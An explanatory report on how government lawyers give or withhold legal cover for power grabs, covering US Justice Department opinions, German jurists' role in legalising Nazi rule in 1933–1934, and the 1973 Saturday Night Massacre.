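# Refusal by government lawyers as a check on power grabs carried out through law

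## What legal cover is and how government lawyers withhold it

Government lawyers tell presidents and ministers what the law allows, certify their orders and defend them in court. Leaders who want to extend their power by legal means, such as a decree or a prosecution, usually need some of these lawyers to cooperate. Some lawyers have refused. Their refusals have sometimes slowed or stopped the leader's plan, but in other cases they changed little except which lawyer signed the document.

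In March 2004 President George W. Bush wanted to renew a secret electronic surveillance programme that ran without court warrants. The attorney general had certified each earlier renewal as lawful, but this time the leaders of the Justice Department concluded that parts of the programme had no legal basis and refused to certify it. Bush renewed it anyway, with a certification from the White House counsel, a lawyer on his own staff. According to a leaked report by the inspector general of the National Security Agency, excerpted by the digital-rights group EFF, the government then sent new letters to the companies cooperating with the programme. The letters told them that the president's counsel had approved the latest authorisation and the attorney general had not, apparently because someone thought the companies needed to know.

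Legal cover is an official legal opinion, signature or court defence that lets others treat a contested act as lawful. A lawyer's signature changes what a general, a company or a judge can reasonably do next, even though it cannot make an illegal act legal. A refusal is a government lawyer's decision not to sign, advise, file or defend, whether by objecting, resigning or accepting dismissal.

In this report, a power grab is an attempt by people in office to use the forms of law to gain or keep power beyond what the law allows. People who attempt one seldom describe it that way, and they often ask the lawyer whether the law allows the act. The same offices and kinds of legal document therefore serve ordinary policy, doubtful policy and power grabs. Some of the best evidence on how legal cover works comes from American disputes about interrogation and military force, which were not about staying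 in office.

### What cover does for the people who rely on it

Legal cover reassures the subordinates who must carry out an act, protects them from later punishment, and gives courts and the public a reason to accept the act.

The American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific show this reassurance most clearly. The military began them in September 2025 against people whom the administration accuses of smuggling drugs, and had killed nearly 200 people by late April 2026, according to Duffy (2026), *The U.S. is still killing people at sea. It must explain why*. Senior government lawyers had questioned the idea long before the first strike, according to The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* (2025). That summer the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions the executive branch by custom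 treats as binding, wrote a classified opinion approving the strikes. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told The Intercept that the internal resistance seemed to have prompted the opinion, which he called a "permission slip". Officers must obey orders unless they are patently illegal, in which case they must disobey. A favourable OLC opinion spares them that choice, as Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield* explains.

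Officials seem to value legal cover most for protecting them from punishment. John Rizzo, once the CIA's general counsel, called OLC's opinions a "golden shield". The doctrine behind the phrase is "entrapment by estoppel", which Wendel explains in *Golden Shields*. Courts do not normally excuse people who misunderstood the criminal law, but they make an exception for someone who reasonably relied on an official assurance that the conduct was lawful, because it would be unfair for the government to give that assurance and then prosecute. In Reuters' *DOJ drafts legal opinion backing immunity for US troops*, a Justice Department spokesperson argued more simply that the orders for the boat strikes were lawful and that personnel who follow lawful orders do not face prosecution.

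Legal cover from OLC has already survived a hostile successor administration once, even though the office had withdrawn the opinions that provided it. In 2002 OLC lawyers approved the CIA's harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects. Price (2020) recounts in *Reliance on Executive Constitutional Interpretation* that the office later withdrew those opinions as unsound and that Justice Department ethics investigators found "poor judgment" in them. Holder had condemned the programme before he became President Barack Obama's attorney general, but in August 2009 he announced that the department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within OLC's guidance. Congress has also put a related defence for interrogators in the U.S. Code. They may plead that they did not know the practices were unlawful, if a person of ordinary sense would not have known either, and good-faith reliance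 on a lawyer's advice should count as an important factor in deciding this.

The extent of this protection is unsettled. *Are Even Torturers Immune from Suit?* (Pines, 2008) described attorney general opinions as a shield against both civil suits and prosecution. Price, who once worked at OLC, thinks this is too generous. He would let a signed opinion from OLC or the attorney general serve as a defence against government enforcement only where its conclusions were objectively reasonable. Other executive directives would count for less, and legal advice would give federal officers no special defence in private damages suits. He also warns that officials who can count on protection will ask for legal advice more readily but will have more reason to corrupt it. Rebecca Ingber, a law professor who used to work at the State Department, told The Intercept that an opinion does not itself confer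 immunity, though good-faith reliance on it would be a significant hurdle for a prosecutor.

The habit of not prosecuting people who relied on a previous administration's legal opinions may protect them as much as legal doctrine does. An administration that broke this habit would make its own opinions worthless as protection, so each has an interest in keeping it. Executive Functions expresses doubt that the habit will fully survive President Donald Trump's second term.

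Courts and the public are harder to satisfy. They can't accept an opinion they haven't seen, which is Duffy's complaint about the boat strikes. OLC's opinion on the operation that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was published, but the administration withheld the one on the boats, as Just Security noted. Publication also exposes an opinion to criticism. In *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, Maurer (2026) read the Venezuela opinion as the work of lawyers motivated to "get to yes".

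Judges can disagree with OLC. In April 2026 it declared the Presidential Records Act, a 1978 law on preserving White House papers, unconstitutional. A month later, according to a Politico report that Currier (2026) reposted, a federal judge ordered the president's aides to keep obeying the act. Cover in court also depends on whether judges believe the government's lawyers. In a letter to Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, the Democratic congressman Raskin (2026) claimed that judges had questioned the truthfulness or good faith of the department's lawyers in hundreds of cases over 18 months. The count comes from a political opponent, but if it is even roughly right, judges trust government lawyers less than they used to.

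### The offices that give cover

In the United States, the attorney general heads the Justice Department and is the government's chief lawyer. According to the Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel*, the duty to advise the president on questions of law dates from 1789, and the attorney general now delegates much of that work to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). OLC's lawyers write opinions for the president and the agencies, settle legal disputes between agencies, and review every proposed executive order for form and legality. Their opinions are binding within the executive branch unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. The attorney general's job can be different in other countries. Britain's attorney general is a politician in the government, while Israel's is a civil servant.

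The White House counsel works directly for the president and needs no Senate confirmation, so when the Justice Department balks, the counsel is a convenient signatory, the named person who signs a legal act and answers for it. Ministries have legal advisers, usually called general counsels in American departments, and the armed forces have military lawyers. Both groups often see a plan before anyone has asked for a formal opinion, but their advice binds fewer people than OLC's does.

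Career government lawyers hold civil-service posts and normally stay when the government changes, while political appointees normally leave with the government that appointed them. An appointee who refuses breaks with the leader who gave them the job, but one who complies may still worry about finding work afterwards. After Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, some Justice Department appointees began to fear for their reputations and law licences, and at least a few considered buying liability insurance, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump DOJ Appointees Scramble for New Jobs After Midterm Defeat*.

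An acting official temporarily fills a vacant post. If the post normally requires the Senate's approval, the president avoids a confirmation vote and can usually end the arrangement just as quickly. Departures create these vacancies. The head of the Civil Division, which defends the administration's policies in court, resigned on 9 November 2026. CBS News' *Top lawyer in Justice Department's Civil Division* (2026) described a wave of exits since the elections. Schwartz's *What does the DOJ’s post-midterms exodus mean for MAGA?* (2026) considers these departures alongside the incoming Democratic majority. A president who expects a hostile Congress has more reason to rely on acting officials.

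### Ways to refuse, from cheap to costly

The easiest way for a government lawyer to refuse is to object privately, in a meeting or a memorandum. The lawyer loses some goodwill, and the superior remains free to ignore the objection. Government lawyers who doubted the boat strikes seem mostly to have gone no further than this, and the strikes went ahead.

Declining to sign goes a step further. The lawyer stays in post, and someone else must sign instead. The risk to the lawyer depends heavily on who is in charge. *Layoffs at the Department of Justice are transforming its workforce* (Johnson, 2025) reported that in February 2025 Pam Bondi, then the new attorney general, warned Justice Department lawyers that anyone who declined to sign a brief or appear in court would face discipline up to termination. Under a rule like that, a lawyer who quietly withholds a signature runs much the same risk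 as one who openly defies the department, so there is much less reason to choose the gentler options.

A lawyer can also ask for reassignment and so keep their salary and, to some extent, a clear conscience. But the superior can then replace them with someone more willing, and outsiders rarely hear of it.

A lawyer who threatens to resign risks the job while still in government, where they may be able to change the decision. The threat works only if the superior minds losing that person, and a lawyer who threatens to leave and then stays will be taken less seriously the next time. Several officials can also make a mass resignation threat, warning that they will all leave if an order goes ahead, which is much harder for the superior to absorb than one departure.

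A government lawyer who resigns publicly gives up the job but draws attention. In 2025 a senior national security prosecutor left the US attorney's office for the Eastern District of Virginia after its new head obtained an indictment of James Comey, a former FBI director and a critic of Trump. "To uphold my oath to the Constitution and country, I hereby resign," the prosecutor wrote. Justice Connection, a nonprofit that helps Justice Department staff find legal and ethics advice, preserves the message in *Resignation Letters*.

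The last way is to refuse, stay, and wait to be fired. The lawyer gives up control over the timing and may leave with a damaged record, but the superior has to carry out the firing and may have to explain it. The previous head of the Virginia office lost his post in roughly this way, after he reportedly refused to prosecute the president's opponents without sufficient evidence.

Many departures are not refusals. Robert, writing in the *ABA Journal*, the American Bar Association's magazine, described some government lawyers who saw a deferred resignation offer as a chance to change how they lived, and others who lost their jobs without warning.

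### Why a refusal stops some acts and not others

A veto point is a step at which one person or body can stop a decision. Government lawyers seldom hold one in the strict sense, because a president or minister can usually overrule or replace them. Their refusals therefore work mostly in indirect ways.

A refusal works partly by causing delay. A replacement has to read the file, and in the meantime an authorisation may lapse or a court deadline may pass. Delay matters most when the leader is working against a fixed date, such as the end of a term. A refusal also exposes the dispute through signs such as a changed signature, a resignation letter, or a new lawyer in court who cannot explain the last one's absence. In 2004, the surveillance companies learned that something was wrong because the signature came from a different office.

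Refusals can also leave an office short of lawyers. By July 2025, 69 of the roughly 110 lawyers in the Federal Programs Branch, which defends government policies in court, had left since Trump's election or announced that they would, according to Reuters' *Two-thirds of the DOJ unit defending Trump policies in court have quit* (2025). Johnson put the whole Justice Department's losses that year at as many as 4,700 people, including those it fired or forced out. Neither figure is a count of refusals, and people left for many reasons. But a government facing hundreds of lawsuits needs lawyers to answer them, and new hires cannot replace years of experience in a few weeks.

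Refusal most often fails because the next person signs. One prosecutor in Virginia would not bring cases against the president's opponents, and his successor obtained the Comey indictment. A leader can keep looking for a willing lawyer and needs only one. Leaders can also reduce the authority of lawyers who object. In February 2025, Trump barred executive branch employees from presenting a legal interpretation as the position of the United States if it contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. Pierga (2026), in *Do or Be Dismissed*, reads the order as strengthening Bondi's warning. Career lawyers can still object, but their objections cannot become the government's official view.

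A president can also partly replace legal cover by pardoning subordinates before they are charged, and Executive Functions predicts that Trump will do this for hundreds and possibly thousands of officials near the end of his term. A pardon protects officials from punishment, but it gives a judge no reason to uphold the act.

A refusal can also be wrong. A lawyer can misread a statute, or let dislike of a policy shape their reading of the law. Bondi aimed her memo at lawyers who refuse to make good-faith arguments "because of their personal political views", and such lawyers surely exist, whatever one thinks of the threat. When one official wrongly refuses, an elected government loses time on a lawful measure, which is part of why people argue over whether unelected lawyers should have this power.

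To tell which kind of refusal occurred, it helps to know whether the lawyer gave reasons in writing, whether a court later agreed with them, and who appointed the lawyer. The officials who would not certify Bush's surveillance programme in 2004 were his own appointees, so a partisan motive is unlikely. Such a motive is harder to rule out when a career lawyer objects to a president of the other party, though the lawyer may still be right.

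## German jurists and the legal justification of Nazi rule, 1933–1934

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet where conservatives outnumbered his National Socialists. Eighteen months later he was both head of government and head of state, and his cabinet could make law without parliament. He gained these powers largely through decrees and statutes, and almost every lawyer whose signature or advice he needed provided it.

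Those lawyers had formal opportunities to refuse. Under the Weimar constitution of 1919, a presidential order was valid only if the chancellor or the responsible minister countersigned it. For measures on policing and criminal law, that usually meant the ministers of the interior and of justice, and in 1933 both were trained lawyers. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, was a long-standing Nazi. Franz Gürtner, the justice minister, was a conservative nationalist who had served two chancellors before Hitler and joined the Nazi party only in 1937, so his signature is better evidence of how lawyers outside the party responded.

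### The Reichstag Fire Decree, February 1933

On the night of 27 February 1933, fire gutted the Reichstag, the parliament building in Berlin. The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed an emergency decree "for the protection of people and state", which Hitler, Frick and Gürtner countersigned. Historians know little about who drafted it. According to *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* (Raithel and Strenge 2000), the only surviving official papers on its origins are the minutes of that day's cabinet meetings, and the interior ministry's files on emergency powers contain nothing about it. The minutes show that Frick compared it to a decree of July 1932, by which an earlier conservative government had imposed a state of emergency on the Berlin region. Two weeks after the fire, Werner Hoche, one of Frick's officials, explained the new decree to lawyers in the *Deutsche Juristen-Zeitung*, a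 leading law journal.

The decree rested on Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president suspend seven basic rights temporarily when public order was in serious danger. It suspended all seven, including personal liberty, free expression and the privacy of the home, "until further notice". It also let the national government decide whether a German state had failed to restore order and, if so, take over its powers. Its stated purpose was defence against communist violence, but within days the Prussian interior ministry extended it to anyone who helped the communists even indirectly.

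The Prussian government had just made SA men, the Nazi party's street fighters, auxiliary police. They and the regular police used the decree to hold people in "protective custody" without trial. Newspapers could no longer appeal against bans, and the authorities eventually applied the decree to church groups and opponents of vaccination. The suspension of rights lasted until 1945. Ernst Fraenkel, a Berlin labour lawyer who fled in 1938, called the decree the "constitutional charter of the Third Reich" in *The Dual State* (1941). Raithel and Strenge think such phrases understate the importance of the Enabling Act that followed. They also stress how much the decree borrowed from Weimar's own emergency orders, because its familiarity to officials made the takeover look legal.

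The decree introduced the death penalty for arson only from 28 February, so it did not apply to Marinus van der Lubbe, the Dutchman whom police had arrested inside the burning Reichstag the day before. On 7 March the cabinet discussed backdating the penalty. Johannes Popitz, a senior finance official, feared that the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court, would not recognise a retroactive death penalty, according to the minutes in German History in Documents and Images' *Kabinettsbesprechung über eine Gesetzesänderung nach dem Reichstagsbrand* (1933). Hitler replied that he would contact the court's president. The government backdated the penalty by statute on 29 March, and in December the Reichsgericht applied it and sentenced van der Lubbe to death.

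### The Enabling Act and the civil service law, spring 1933

The government still depended on the president for emergency decrees, and the Reichstag could in theory demand their repeal. The Enabling Act, which the Reichstag passed on 23 March, removed both limits. Frick's ministry prepared the bill, but the roll-call record in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey 2010) shows that Frick and the conservative leader Ernst Oberfohren introduced it as members of parliament. Hindenburg, Hitler, Frick and the foreign and finance ministers signed it. The act let the cabinet pass laws by itself for four years, including laws that departed from the constitution, so long as they did not affect the president's rights or the existence of parliament.

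The Enabling Act of 1933 also had precedents. Schneider (1953) traces such acts back to August 1914, when the Reichstag willingly empowered the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, to take measures against economic harm during the war. The Bundesrat went on to legislate on matters only remotely connected to such harm. A ministry lawyer in 1933 could therefore tell himself that Germany had done this before, but only by overlooking that the police had arrested the communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and that SA men lined the hall during the vote.

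The cabinet used its new power on 7 April to pass the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Frick's officials drafted it, and Hitler, Frick and the finance minister signed it. It required ministries to retire officials of "non-Aryan" descent and let them dismiss anyone whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty. At Hindenburg's urging, it exempted front-line veterans and officials who had served since before the war. Judges and prosecutors are civil servants in Germany, so the law applied to the courts as well as the ministries. A companion law of the same day, which Gürtner signed, let the authorities strike Jewish lawyers off the register, with similar exemptions. These exemptions allowed Fraenkel, a veteran, to keep practising for five more years.

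Together, the two laws removed hundreds of judges and prosecutors and many more private lawyers. Social Democrats and Jewish jurists had been prominent defenders of the republic and were among the most likely to object to what came next. Everyone who stayed had seen how easily the government could end a legal career.

### The law of 3 July 1934 and the Röhm killings

By mid-1934 Hitler felt threatened from two sides. The SA under Ernst Röhm wanted to supplant the army, and conservatives around the vice-chancellor, Franz von Papen, hoped that Hindenburg would rein him in. Between 30 June and 2 July squads of the SS, the party's elite guard, shot Röhm and other SA leaders. They also killed people with no link to the SA, among them the previous chancellor, Kurt von Schleicher, his wife, and Papen's aide Edgar Jung. Hitler said 77 people had died. According to *Carl Schmitt's Ultimate Emergency*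 (Vagts 2012), later research puts the number at two or three times that, and no one ever produced evidence of the coup Hitler claimed to have prevented.

No court had authorised the killings, which were murder under the criminal code. On 3 July the cabinet passed a one-sentence law declaring the measures taken on those three days to put down treason lawful as "state self-defence". Hitler, Frick and Gürtner signed it. The law retroactively gave the killers complete protection from prosecution, which the American "golden shield" opinions only approximate.

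Krausnick (1954), in *Der 30. Juni 1934*, reports the defence later offered for Gürtner's part. Gürtner's defenders argued that without a statute, any criminal could have pleaded reason of state. They said the law preserved the principle that a crime remains a crime unless legislation excuses it, and implied that prosecutors could pursue every killing Hitler had not ordered. Krausnick thinks this defence hardly merits a reply. At best, he writes, it shows how readily the non-Nazi ministers accepted real responsibility in return for vague promises.

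On 12 July 1934 Hermann Göring, the Prussian prime minister, addressed the country's senior prosecutors, with the SS leaders Himmler and Heydrich beside him. He told them that no authority could claim a right to examine the Röhm purge now that a statute covered it, and that the law and the Führer's will were one. He also told them to punish any excesses. Gürtner, the justice minister, closed the meeting by thanking him and saying that the prosecutors could leave with a feeling of inner security. Some prosecutors in Silesia acted on the instruction about excesses and opened cases over shootings that nobody at the top had ordered. Hitler quashed the cases. According to testimony that Krausnick finds credible, Gürtner got him to do so in proper form.

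### Carl Schmitt's defence of the killings

By August 1934 Carl Schmitt, one of Germany's best-known constitutional lawyers, was a professor in Berlin and editor of the *Deutsche Juristen-Zeitung*. On 1 August he published an article in the journal titled "The Führer Protects Justice", which Vagts has translated in full.

Schmitt begins by claiming that in 1917 the imperial government knew mutinous sailors had dealings with socialist members of parliament, but the Reichstag insisted on the parties' constitutional rights and on conclusive proof of treason. A year later the state collapsed. Schmitt concludes that legal scruples destroyed Germany, and that learning this lesson gave Hitler "the right and the power to found a new state". Vagts points out that legal scruples did not cause the collapse, since the army had lost the war and asked the government to make peace.

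Schmitt then turns to Hitler's claim, in a speech to the Reichstag on 13 July, to have acted as the German people's supreme judge, and takes it literally. He argues that judging is part of leading, and that anyone who separates the two makes the judge either a rival leader or a rival leader's tool, and so turns the courts against the state.

In the third step of his argument, Schmitt rejects a defence that a conventional lawyer might have offered, that the killings were emergency measures, illegal when done and excused afterwards by the law of 3 July. Accepting it would mean conceding that the killings needed an excuse. Schmitt claims instead that Hitler's act "was true judging" and not subject to law at all, since all law comes from the people's right to life. In his view, the statute only marked out the act's limits in time and subject matter. Schmitt went further than Gürtner, who at least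 assumed that killing required a statute to make it lawful.

In 1932 the Reichsgericht had described judicial independence as protection for the citizen against a hostile government. Schmitt writes that this made sense under the old system, but that judges who repeated it now would become enemies of the state. He also notes that French administrative courts had long declined to review certain political "acts of government", and argues that if liberal states allowed this, a Führer state must allow far more.

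Finally, he concedes that killings outside the three days, or without Hitler's authority, were grave wrongs that called for severe prosecution. But he removes most of this limit by arguing that, in doubtful cases, the courts should not decide which killings Hitler had authorised. A prosecutor who accepted this could never be sure of having a case.

Vagts finds the article ambiguous because Schmitt treats the purge as a proper use of emergency powers in some places and implies in others that law is irrelevant in Hitler's state. Vagts thinks that by August Schmitt had no reason to write out of fear of becoming a victim, although he had been close to Schleicher.

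### Merging the presidency and the chancellorship, August 1934

On the evening of the day Schmitt's article appeared, Hitler told his ministers that Hindenburg had at most 24 hours to live. Frick presented a bill to unite the presidency with the chancellorship and transfer the president's powers to Hitler when Hindenburg died. The Enabling Act had left the president's rights untouched, but a law of January 1934 had since given the government power to make new constitutional law.

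The Bundesarchiv's *Ministerbesprechung vom 1. August 1934, 21.30 Uhr* (1934), the minutes of the cabinet meeting, records no objection to the bill. The only disagreement was about signatures. Göring proposed that every minister sign because the law was so important; Frick thought this unwise and wanted joint signatures only on a proclamation about the death. The foreign minister backed Göring, and the cabinet agreed. Minutes can leave out dissent, but every minister signed the law except the economics minister, who was ill. The text reproduced by the Virginia Holocaust Museum (1934) includes the names of Gürtner and of Papen, whose aide the SS had murdered a month earlier.

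The law made Hitler supreme commander, and the defence minister told the same meeting that he would have the soldiers swear loyalty to Hitler personally as soon as Hindenburg died. They did so on 2 August, but the statute prescribing the new oath came only on 20 August.

### Josef Hartinger and the Dachau indictments

A few prosecutors applied the ordinary law until someone stopped them. The best-documented is Josef Hartinger, a deputy prosecutor in Munich whose district included the concentration camp at Dachau. The camp opened in March 1933 to hold people in protective custody, and the SS took over as guards in April. They soon reported that they had shot four prisoners trying to escape. German law required an inquiry into any unnatural death in custody, so Hartinger went to the camp with a medical examiner, Moritz Flamm. Three of the prisoners were dead, and Hartinger and Flamm found that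 they were Jewish and that the guards had shot them at the base of the skull. The fourth died in hospital four days after the shooting, under SS guard.

Over several weeks, Hartinger and Flamm documented more deaths. Sebastian Nefzger had supposedly killed himself, but Flamm's autopsy found heavy bruising across his back and cuts on his wrists that went into the bone. Another of the dead, Alfred Strauss, was a 30-year-old Munich lawyer. By the beginning of June, Hartinger had narrowed the file to four strong cases, which implicated the commandant, the camp doctor and the chief administrator.

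Accounts differ on who signed the indictments. According to Facing History, an educational nonprofit, Hartinger's superior Karl Wintersberger refused to sign them, so Hartinger wrote and signed them himself overnight and told his wife he had signed his own death sentence. Others say Wintersberger signed them after warning Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, as a courtesy. The Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, Bavaria's state history museum, credits Wintersberger with uncovering the murders. Both men probably deserve some credit, though only Hartinger seems to have pressed the case without hesitating.

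The charges never reached a court. Adolf Wagner, the Nazi party chief in Munich, intercepted the file and locked it in a desk. Himmler replaced the commandant, and the killings stopped for a time. Hartinger was soon moved to a provincial post, and in 1934 Wintersberger's successor closed the investigations. Flamm lost his position and died that year in suspicious circumstances.

American soldiers found the papers after the war. On 19 December 1945 a prosecutor offered four of the reports to the main Nuremberg tribunal. After the first, the tribunal's president told him he need not read the details, according to the transcript on the French history site PHDN. A German court later used the evidence against one of the guards and sentenced him to life in prison for another Dachau killing. Hartinger's work gave the camp's prisoners only a few weeks' reprieve, but it left a record that the regime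 failed to destroy.

### Why so few refused

In 1946 Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher whom the Nazis had dismissed from his chair, gave German lawyers a convenient explanation for their compliance with Nazi rule. He argued that legal positivism, the doctrine that a valid statute binds whether or not it is just, had left them defenceless against criminal laws because they had been trained to think that "a law is a law".

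The events of 1933 and 1934 do not fit well with the claim that positivism led German lawyers to accept Nazi rule. Schmitt despised positivism and dismissed law cut off from the people's right to life as "a positivistic weaving together of compulsory norms which a clever criminal scorns". Hartinger and the Silesian prosecutors, by contrast, did what strict positivists would do and applied the code as it stood. A profession that followed the letter of the law would have charged the killers of 30 June before the cabinet passed the statute legalising the killings. Ingo Müller argues in *Hitler's Justice* (1991) that judges often went beyond what Nazi legislation required, and that positivism served afterwards as an excuse. Michael Stolleis, in his history of German public law between 1914 and 1945, shows that many constitutional scholars had turned against positivism well before 1933.

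Müller puts more weight on political sympathy. Much of the judiciary had begun its career under the Kaiser, disliked the republic and feared the left more than the right. This helps explain Gürtner, who was not a Nazi in 1933 but also wanted an authoritarian state. The historian Hans Mommsen argues that conservatives had prepared the legal instruments before Hitler used them. Raithel and Strenge accept much of that continuity but insist that the powers were used in new ways and for new aims.

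Ambition also mattered, and the purge created vacancies for ambitious jurists. Schmitt joined the party in May 1933 and took his Berlin chair that year. Fear played a part too, although it explains less than one might think. The regime murdered a former chancellor, but the known penalties for legal officials who objected were mostly transfer or early retirement. In 1940 Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg, protested to Gürtner about the secret killing of disabled patients. Gürtner told him that a judge who could not accept the Führer's will as a source of law could not remain one, and Kreyssig retired on a pension. Few others tested the limits, and nobody in 1934 could know that the penalties would be so light.

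Most historians now reject positivism as the main cause and combine the other explanations, giving them different weights. Fraenkel's account explains why the combination was so effective. He described a "normative state", in which courts went on applying statutes to contracts, taxes and ordinary crime, alongside a "prerogative state", in which the police and the party acted without legal limits. A lawyer could work for years in the first and think the second was not his concern, even though his work made both seem more respectable.

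The other common defence was that staying in office prevented worse. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg examined it in 1947, when it tried sixteen judges, prosecutors and justice ministry officials. The tribunal heard 138 witnesses, according to the judgment in the Legal Tools database. It convicted ten defendants, chiefly for crimes committed through the wartime courts, so it never ruled on the laws of 1933 and 1934 as such. After Gürtner died in 1941, his deputy, Franz Schlegelberger, ran the ministry for a year and a half. Schlegelberger argued at trial that if he had resigned, a worse man would have taken his place, and a worse man did replace him in 1942. The judges still sentenced Schlegelberger to life in prison, finding that he had handed over to the regime the courts he claimed to be protecting.

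## The Saturday Night Massacre, October 1973

The argument that a worse man would take the job came up again in Washington in October 1973, among lawyers who faced none of the dangers of Nazi Germany. President Richard Nixon wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused to do it and left office. Robert Bork, the next official in line, fired Cox the same evening, a Saturday, and the press soon called the episode the Saturday Night Massacre.

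### The promise and the regulation

In June 1972 burglars working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. By the following spring, evidence of a cover-up pointed to the White House, and the attorney general had resigned. Nixon chose Elliot Richardson to replace him. The Senate, which had to confirm Richardson, did not trust a department under Nixon's control to investigate Nixon, so Richardson promised the Judiciary Committee that he would appoint a special prosecutor and would not dismiss him without serious cause. He picked Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor who had been solicitor general, the official who argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court.

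After negotiating the terms with the committee, Richardson also wrote the arrangement into a Justice Department regulation. The regulation gave Cox authority to investigate the break-in, the 1972 election and allegations against the president and his staff. Cox could go to court, and he alone would decide whether to contest a claim of executive privilege, the president's asserted right to keep his advisers' discussions confidential. No one could remove him "except for extraordinary improprieties on his part".

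Ruling on the firing in *Nader v. Bork*, federal judge Gesell (1973) explained that the promise to the Senate had no legal effect, whatever its moral weight, because Congress had neither passed a law protecting Cox nor made his post subject to confirmation. The regulation did have the force of law, he wrote, because an attorney general who limits his own power by regulation must respect the limit. But a later attorney general might still try to revoke the regulation.

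### From the tapes to the firing

In July 1973 a former White House aide revealed that Nixon had secretly recorded his own conversations. Cox subpoenaed some of the tapes on 23 July (Nixon Library, 2023). Nixon claimed executive privilege and refused. The trial judge, John Sirica, ordered him to hand over the tapes for private inspection, and on 12 October a federal appeals court upheld the order. Nixon now had to comply, appeal to the Supreme Court or find a way round Cox.

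On Monday 15 October Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, told Richardson that the president would prepare his own version of the tapes and have Cox fired. Richardson replied that he would resign. Later that day Haig came back with a compromise. John Stennis, a conservative Democratic senator from Mississippi, would listen to the tapes and verify a version that the White House had prepared. Stennis was 72, hard of hearing, and still recovering from a gunshot wound.

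Richardson thought the Stennis plan worth trying and sent it to Cox in writing on Wednesday. Cox turned it down. He did not think the public should have to trust one man working in secret, and he doubted that a summary would serve as evidence in a criminal trial. The White House also wanted him to stop asking the courts for more recordings. On Friday evening Nixon announced that he would go ahead with the plan anyway and ordered Cox to stop seeking presidential tapes or papers through the courts, although the regulation left that decision to Cox.

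At a televised press conference on Saturday afternoon, Cox explained why he could not obey. Bork, then the solicitor general, went down the hall to watch. Much of what we know about the next few hours comes from a chronology that the Justice Department compiled in July 1987, when President Ronald Reagan had nominated Bork to the Supreme Court. The White House lawyers Stephens, Cox (Christopher Cox, not the prosecutor) and colleagues (1987) circulated it in *The Firing of Archibald Cox*. They wanted to defend Bork, but the chronology records conflicting accounts and draws partly on a book by James Doyle, who had been the prosecutor's press officer.

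Richardson called Bork and William Ruckelshaus, the deputy attorney general, into his office and told them he could not fire Cox because of his promise to the Senate. He asked whether Ruckelshaus could. Ruckelshaus felt bound by the same commitment and said no. Richardson then asked Bork, who walked around the room thinking. Bork said he could fire Cox but ought to resign afterwards.

Richardson went to see Nixon, who told him that the Middle East was close to another conflict and that the Soviet Union was exploiting his apparent weakness. Nixon asked him to fire Cox now and resign a week later. Richardson refused and resigned immediately. Haig then phoned Ruckelshaus with the same order and request, and Ruckelshaus also refused. He wrote a resignation letter, though the White House claimed to have fired him. Before the call ended, Bork came on the line and Haig asked him to come to the White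 House.

At the White House, Bork signed a letter that the president's lawyers had drafted. It cited the succession rules that had made him acting attorney general that day, and discharged Cox "as instructed by the President". In his written order to Bork, *Letter Directing the Acting Attorney General To Discharge the Director*, Nixon (1973) told him to take the special prosecutor's work back into the Justice Department and said he expected the investigations to continue there "with full vigor". Haig, with Bork's agreement, had FBI agents seal Cox's offices.

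### Why Bork complied

Bork gave several reasons for dismissing Cox. He thought the order was lawful, because no statute restricted the president's power to dismiss Cox. He had made no promise to the Senate about Cox, since Nixon had chosen him as solicitor general before choosing Richardson as attorney general. He thought Nixon would get rid of Cox anyway. He also believed he was the last official in the department's line of succession, so if he refused, the White House would bring in someone of its own and many senior staff would leave.

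The Los Angeles Times' *Bork Defends His ’73 Firing of Cox* reports Bork's 1987 testimony that his first instinct had been to fire Cox and resign at once, so that nobody would take him for an "apparatchik". He said he stayed because Richardson and Ruckelshaus persuaded him that the department needed continuity.

The evidence that Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged Bork not to resign is fairly good. Bork told the Senate in 1973 that both men had urged him to stay on as acting attorney general, when either could easily have contradicted him. In Doyle's book, Ruckelshaus even offers that he and Richardson will say so publicly. It's less clear that they wanted Bork to fire Cox. In Doyle's account, Richardson told Bork that "somebody has got to do it" and that Bork had the nerve and the brains. But Bork testified in 1973 that neither man urged him either way, because they regarded the moral choice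 as his. Although they had refused the order themselves, they seem to have accepted that Bork could comply, and to have asked him mainly not to leave afterwards.

### Arguments about his choice

The case for Bork rests largely on what he did next to keep the investigation from collapsing. His first call after returning to the department was to Henry Petersen, the head of the Criminal Division, to ask him to stay. When Haig told him to fire three of Cox's senior lawyers as well, he refused, according to a 1975 *Newsweek* report in the chronology. He met with two of those lawyers, Henry Ruth and Philip Lacovara, and promised that they could carry on as before and go to court for evidence. "I hope you guys have strong cases," he told them, because he expected people to accuse him of sabotaging any they lost.

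Schlegelberger had told the Nuremberg judges that he stayed in office to prevent something worse. Bork's version of the argument is much stronger because the people he claimed to be protecting kept their jobs and eventually won. But that first weekend, their independence depended on his word. Ruth and Lacovara told him that White House interference had made it impossible to look impartial, and that Petersen, their new supervisor, would probably be a witness in the case. Public anger over the following days may have protected the staff as much as Bork did.

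The argument against Bork starts with the law. Richardson's regulation allowed Cox to be fired only for extraordinary impropriety, and the government admitted in court that he had committed none. Cox lost his job because he insisted that Nixon obey a court order. Asked about the regulation at a press conference on 24 October, Bork replied that firing Cox had obviously amended it, and dismissed any argument to the contrary as a "legalism". On that view, a regulation restrains an attorney general only until he decides to break it, so Richardson's would have been worthless from the start.

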